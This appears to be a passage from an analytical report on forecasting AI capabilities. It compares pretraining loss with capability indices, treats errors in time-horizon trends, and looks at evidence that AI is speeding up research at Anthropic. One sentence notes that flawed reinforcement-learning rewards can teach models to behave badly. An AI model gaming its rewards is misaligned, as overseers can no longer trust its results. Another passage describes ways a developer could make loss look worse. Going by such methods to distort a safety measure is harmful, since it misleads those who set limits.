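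An agent with a short 80% horizon can also succeed occasionally on much longer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the ordinary curve described above, an agent would complete about a fifth of 24-hour tasks. Whether that counts as being able to do them depends on how easily a person can check the work and try again.

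Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading a converted horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand over to an agent. It doesn't show that the ECI ranks models wrongly or that METR mismeasured its own tasks. To predict performance at work, evaluators should fit the conversion to workplace results, separately for each kind of task.

### Prediction loss on text

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They measure how well it does this on text kept out of training. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it, and N is the number of tokens, the loss is

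L = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. Loss has no pass mark, so a better model can keep lowering it until only the unpredictability of the text itself remains.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that AI developers use loss as a common measure and as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI published figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out material from its own code. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model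 will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it to set limits.

The drawback that matters most for measuring ability is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures that Kaplan published:

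| Model | Loss on its developer's data | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

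These AECI values come from a newer publication than the September values discussed earlier, so only comparisons within the table are safe. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's models in their public settings.

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but an AECI 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would put the weaker model first. Epoch AI's public index supports Kaplan here, with an ECI of 137.6 for GPT-4.5 and 147.1 for o3, and 90% intervals that don't overlap.

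Loss predicts ability better among recent Claude models. A straight line through Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 gives about 0.73 AECI points for each drop of 0.001 in loss. For three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, the line predicts AECIs of 178.7, 183.8 and 188.2. The actual values were 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Errors of two or three points are small enough to make the estimate useful for a model at the ceiling. But at a loss of 0.279, the same line predicts 148.7, which is 8 points too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The line works only while the rest of the training has a similar effect.

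The relationship between loss and ability may also have changed at OpenAI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The Swedish outlet Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows a matching change in trend.

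According to Techkoll, a METR research note of 5 December gives a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer, and both indices let them do so. Getting better at this could raise scores while loss barely changes, and the balance between this skill and loss has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its research reports. The hypothesis fits the table well, since o1 and o3 improved mainly by reasoning for longer.

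Comparisons between developers are harder still. Anthropic's 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761 come from different text, so the smaller number doesn't mean a better model. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token covers 10% more text, the loss per token rises by about 10% even when the model predicts the text equally well. At a loss of 0.9, that is a rise of about 0.09, more than OpenAI's total improvement from 2022 to 2025 on the trend that Cotra and colleagues fitted. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove this distortion.

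Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can easily make their loss look worse. 机器之心 lists several ways, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not harm the final product, whereas a developer who wanted a lower ECI would have to sell a weaker model or lie about it. Evaluators who use loss to estimate ability should worry about these changes even when nobody intends to mislead, because a harmless adjustment to training could look like a drop in ability.

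The third drawback is how developers would respond to a policy that limited only pretraining. Kaplan expects they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to behave badly. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside measures taken after training, such as the ECI.

For a model at the ceiling, loss is best used to set the centre of a prior on ability. Unlike a prior based on release dates, this doesn't assume that the new model follows the past trend over time. The evaluator should fit the conversion from loss to ability on recent models from the same developer and give the prior a spread of at least three AECI points. If the developer has changed its reinforcement learning, the spread should be far wider, since the AECI rose by 10.5 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no change in loss.

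## How far a trend can be trusted above the hardest items

Forecasts of AI ability often give a crossing date, when a trend line reaches some level, such as tasks that take a person a month. A crossing date can be wrong because the newest model is misplaced on the scale, because the trend line has the wrong slope, or because the scale stops meaning the same thing above its hardest items. Past data give a fair idea of the size of the first two errors but little idea of the third, since nobody has results from above the hardest items.

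### Errors in a crossing date

If a time horizon is h now and doubles every d months, the number of months until it reaches H is

T = d × log₂(H / h)

METR puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A 16-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 160 hours at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or to about 52 hours at the older doubling time of seven months. The table gives the months needed to reach 160 hours, or four working weeks.

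| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 15.2 | 29.6 |
| 16 hours | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| 55 hours | 5.5 | 10.8 |

The interval for the starting point covers 2.7 doublings, so going from one end to the other shifts the crossing date for every target by almost 10 months at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one. An error in the doubling time matters more as the target gets further away. The two rates give dates 11 months apart for a target of 160 hours and 23 months apart for a target of 1,600 hours.

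The two errors tend to reinforce each other. If the newest model's estimate is too high and raises the trend line, the line starts too high and rises too steeply, and both errors make the predicted crossing date earlier. Extrapolating from the fitted line instead of the newest model's own estimate helps a little, because the line averages over many models.

METR's error bars for single models don't show how uncertain the trend is. METR resamples task families, tasks and attempts separately for each AI model, as *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. Separate resampling misses any error the models share. To get an interval for the doubling time, an evaluator should draw one set of tasks, refit every model to it, fit the trend line, and repeat this a few hundred times.

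### Slopes hold up better than levels

In the November 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler estimated how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

If every human time is off by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic chart shifts but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the crossing date by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

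An error that grows with task length changes the slope. One such error, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is the bias from more skilled people completing the harder tasks. Suppose the recorded times are right for 15-minute tasks, but tasks recorded as 16 hours would take an ordinary professional 32 hours. A model family that progresses from the shorter tasks to the longer ones has doubled its horizon six times in recorded time but seven times in an ordinary professional's time. A recorded doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 3.1 months, a 14% change, which is larger than any of ErnestScribbler's variations produced.

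The choice of tasks can affect a trend more than the human times do. METR's move to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, and random selections of benchmarks changed the yearly rate on Ho and colleagues' scale by about a fifth in either direction. The choice of period matters too. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A published doubling time means little without the task suite and dates used to calculate it.

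Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's model does not use release dates, so the exponential growth on its chart is purely an observation. The past trend is more credible because it was not built into the method, but the method also gives no reason to expect the trend to continue.

### Why ceiling models dominate claims of acceleration

To show that progress has sped up, an evaluator usually picks a break date and divides the slope after it by the slope before it. The later slope comes from only a few models, and the newest of them are often at the ceiling. In a least-squares fit the slope is

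b = Σ (t − t̄) y / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t is a model's release date, t̄ the average date and y the model's ability. A model's influence on the slope therefore grows with its distance from the average date.

Suppose a developer releases five models at three-month intervals after the break. A one-point error in the newest model's estimated ability changes the later slope by 0.8 points a year, while the same error for the middle model doesn't change it at all. If the true pace was 15 points a year before the break and 29 after it, the true ratio is 1.9. Overestimating the newest model by four points raises the ratio to 2.1, and underestimating it by four lowers it to 1.7. If the newest model's estimate has a standard error of four points and the others have standard errors of two, the newest model accounts for 73% of the variance in the later slope.

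Errors shared by all five models have other effects. If the link to a new benchmark places all five too high by the same amount, the slope is unchanged but a jump appears at the break. If distances above the break come out 20% too large, a steady pace shows up as a ratio of 1.2. Near the ceiling, a penalty or a prior can also hide an acceleration by pulling down the newest models' ability estimates.

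Tracking models over a longer period makes the estimated trend much more precise. If every model is measured with a standard error of two points, the slope through five models over one year has a standard error of 2.5 points a year. With nine models over two years, it falls to 1.0. This improvement depends on having items hard enough to measure the four extra models as precisely as the first five.

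### Epoch AI's test on four measures

Testing how well each curve predicts results it was not fitted to is fairer than comparing two slopes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. Epoch AI tried eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, predicted the results of models released in the following six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process.

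Progress since 2023 had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across those three. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

On WeirdML, a single straight line was the best predictor. Epoch AI suggests this benchmark tests something developers have not been training for, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

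The ceiling affects this test in two ways. Epoch AI fitted its curves by unweighted least squares, so a model with a very uncertain ability estimate counts as much as one measured precisely on hundreds of items. Its standard data set also includes only models that set a new record, which favours overestimates. If two equally able models each have a standard error of one point, the higher estimate will on average be 0.6 points too high, and with a standard error of four points, 2.3 points too high. As models approach the ceiling and standard errors grow, this selection alone makes the record rise faster. Epoch AI repeated the test with all the main numbered releases from three developers, and the conclusions held, so the effect was probably small.

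Epoch AI also checked whether removing a single observation would change which curve performed best. For each measure, several upward-bending curves remained plausible, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot pin down a growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar result with a different method. Four curves fitted to the TH1.1 data predicted left-out results about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

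The data can support a claim that progress has sped up without supporting any particular forecast for 2029. Suppose one curve doubles every four months, while another takes four months to double the first time and 10% less time for each doubling after that. After a year the second curve is 1.3 times as high as the first, a gap that could easily fall within METR's intervals. It is 6.5 times as high after two years and more than 7,000 times as high after three, and it reaches infinity after 40 months.

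### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 on the AECI, meaning that a year at the newer rate brings about as much progress as two to four years at the earlier rate. Such a wide range is unsurprising for a model whose estimated ability was above the difficulty of most of its benchmarks.

METR studied the question again with more models and far more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval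 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest is well below the interval's lower bound, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low in the first part of the baseline and accurate later, the baseline would be too steep and the true ratio would be higher. If they were too low throughout the baseline, part of the apparent acceleration would be a correction of that error.

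Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AECI trend is therefore the main measurement that outsiders can assess, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

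The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, includes a threshold based on the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) quotes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses the threshold when capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

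The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it doesn't show whether the ratio is above 2. METR also lists an unusually slow baseline, which would make the denominator too small, among the reasons its estimate could be too high. If Anthropic's earlier pace was 17 points a year instead of 15, a later pace of 29 gives a ratio of 1.7. A rule that depends on a ratio should fix the baseline period in advance.

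Evidence from outside the benchmarks would be valuable here, since saturation doesn't affect it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Cotra works out how much faster researchers' labour would have to become for this to be true. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend on experiments as well as labour, so in a simple economic model labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find raises the figure to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is interesting but weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own speed and the squaring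 is an assumption.

### One jump or a steeper line?

A ratio of slopes assumes that the pace changed at the break. A single large improvement can produce nearly the same chart. To allow for both, an evaluator can fit

y = a + bt + J + c(t − t₀)

to models released after the break date t₀, and y = a + bt to the earlier ones. J is the size of the jump and c the change in slope. Leaving J out forces the two lines to meet at t₀, and any real jump then makes the later slope look steeper. With the five models used above, each point of jump adds about 1.3 points a year.

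Three histories would therefore produce the same fitted pace of 29 points a year when the earlier pace was 15:

| What happened at the break | Jump | Later pace | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace rose | none | 29 points a year | 1.9 |
| A jump, and the pace rose | 3.4 points | 24.5 points a year | 1.6 |
| A jump only | 10.5 points | 15 points a year | 1.0 |

The best model's forecast gain over the next two years is 58 points in the first case, 49 in the second and 30 in the third.

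A jump in Anthropic's trend would most naturally fall at Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger class of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump with no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9.

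dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, raises the figure to 1.69. These fits still show an acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's.

dprkay also raises a problem with counting data points. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points differently, which dprkay takes to mean that they are versions of the same pretrained model. If so, they add little independent evidence about the trend. The slope also depends on which models the fit includes. Opus models alone gain 34.8 points a year on dprkay's lines, against 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. Those rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake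 the larger ones. The Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos outputs, and that would be a temporary gain.

The trend in the public index, ECI, is another reason for caution. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist separates that trend by developer. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. On this reading, Anthropic may have sped up because it made the same change in training a year later, with AI research assistants contributing less. METR instead attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and outsiders can't resolve the conflict because Anthropic redacted the relevant evidence. nostalgebraist's reading also makes a further doubling of the pace less certain, because a developer can adopt reasoning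 training only once.

Finally, dprkay suggests that the index may tend to show a straight line even when underlying progress isn't steady, because people design benchmarks in response to the latest models. If so, a straight stretch is weaker evidence of steady progress than it seems, and a bend is stronger evidence that the pace has changed.

### Can an agent split a long task into short ones?

Even if the starting point and slope are right, a forecast of 400 hours may not mean what readers expect. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal increases in human time don't always mean equal increases in difficulty, and companies' internal results suggest much shorter horizons on real work. Cotra raises a different problem in the March post on underestimated capabilities, which is that few year-long tasks are a single piece of work like fixing one bug. A one-hour debugging job is nearly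 impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and people almost always break up a project that takes years.

If every large project could be split into smaller tasks, an agent that consistently finishes 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months, and people benefit from understanding the whole project.

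An agent's horizon on long projects depends heavily on how well it can divide work and check it, which a suite of shorter tasks hardly tests. Suppose a 400-hour project consists of ten 40-hour parts and an agent has an independent 93% chance of completing each. It finishes the whole project 48% of the time, so its horizon on such projects is a little under 400 hours. If the agent can tell when a part has failed and try it once more, it finishes the project 95% of the time, and its horizon is far longer. The same 93% success rate on 40-hour tasks gives a horizon of about 3,000 hours on METR's usual curve, which has a slope of 0.6.

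One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A task that a team can't finish much faster than one person would count as truly long. The idea is promising for tasks above 100 hours, but an evaluator would have to link it to the existing scale like any other new set of items.

### Forecasts and outcomes

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's longest 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Because the recent pace looked faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that by December the horizon, if it could still be measured, would exceed 100 hours.

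Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The revision also drew on a count of solved tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. A count like this is a good supplement to a time horizon at the benchmark's ceiling because it doesn't depend on the fitted curve.

By early September, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours, already at the top of Cotra's January range. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best model would reach about 86 hours by the end of December. The January median was therefore too low, and the March revision looks roughly right. Cotra's forecasts can't be scored exactly because Kinniment and colleagues measured the later models on a suite with different tasks. Cotra had expected METR to have trouble building new tasks from a similar distribution.

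The same period offers a rough test of the two trends. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late November 2025. Nine months later, a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of 13 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time would have given 30 hours. METR measured 40 hours, which is closer to the faster trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points.

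Forecasters have also expected too much. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. A forecast for 2026 was too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's later estimate.

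If the best model reaches 86 hours by the end of December, Cotra's January median will have been 1.8 doublings too low, while the eight-hour scenario for August 2025 was 1.8 doublings too high. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a one-year forecast should allow for an error of about two doublings in either direction, which is about seven months at the current pace.

### Testing a trend on hidden items

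An evaluator can test extrapolation by removing the hardest items from the data, refitting the scale, predicting how each model will do on the removed items, and comparing the predictions with the real results. The test only works for models that fail a fair share of the removed items.

METR places tasks on its scale by how long people take to complete them, so a task keeps its position even when it is left out of the fit. Suppose METR leaves out the 31 tasks of at least eight hours in TH1.1 and the refit still gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three and a half hours. With a slope of 0.6, the model should pass a 12-hour task 32% of the time. If the omitted tasks typically take that long, it should pass about 10 of the 31 on a first attempt, though chance alone would produce anything from 5 to 15. Passing 20 would show that the curve falls too steeply, but passing 12 would show very little, so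 31 tasks can reveal only large departures from the curve. The range of chance results is even wider once related tasks and the uncertainty in the horizon are taken into account.

On a scale like the ECI, an evaluator also has to place the hidden benchmark using only older models' results, because otherwise the newer models' scores would help set the difficulty used to predict them. The evaluator then predicts the newer models' scores on that benchmark from their results on all the others. This tests the link and the curve together, and an extension relies on both.

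**Counting the misses.** Each prediction needs an interval. If 20 independent predictions have accurate 90% intervals, about two results should fall outside them, and there is only a 4% chance that five or more will. The direction of the errors also matters. If models do better than predicted on nearly all the hidden items, the scale exaggerates the difficulty of its upper end, and further extrapolation will underestimate the models. Because prediction errors for the same model tend to be correlated, the evaluator should also count how many models have misses.

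**Refitting without the ceiling models.** The evaluator then refits the trend without the models whose estimates lack a firm upper limit. Dropping every model released after a certain date is better than dropping only those at the ceiling, because removing the best performers and keeping their weaker contemporaries would flatten the trend even if every estimate were exact. If the slope changes by more than its standard error, it depends on the ceiling models, and the report should give both slopes.

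**Stating the tested range.** A forecast has been tested only up to the longest gap over which it has proved accurate. Epoch AI mainly tested forecasts six months ahead and also measured errors up to twelve months, so its results support forecasts of about that length. The same applies to distance on the scale. The longest TH1.1 task takes about 30 hours, so hiding all tasks above eight hours tests an extrapolation by a factor of nearly four. The longer suite that METR published in November permits a stronger test, which is to fit the models to tasks of up to 30 hours and predict their results on the tasks that METR added.

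A sensible rule is to extrapolate no further beyond the hardest item than the hidden-items test did. For TH1.1 the limit would be about 110 hours, which a trend with a 3.6-month doubling time reaches about seven months after it passes 30 hours. The evaluator should choose the distance before running the test and shorten it if the predictions fail. Anyone who needs a number beyond the limit can publish scenarios from at least two curves that passed the test, and give the date when the curves begin to differ by more than a factor of two.
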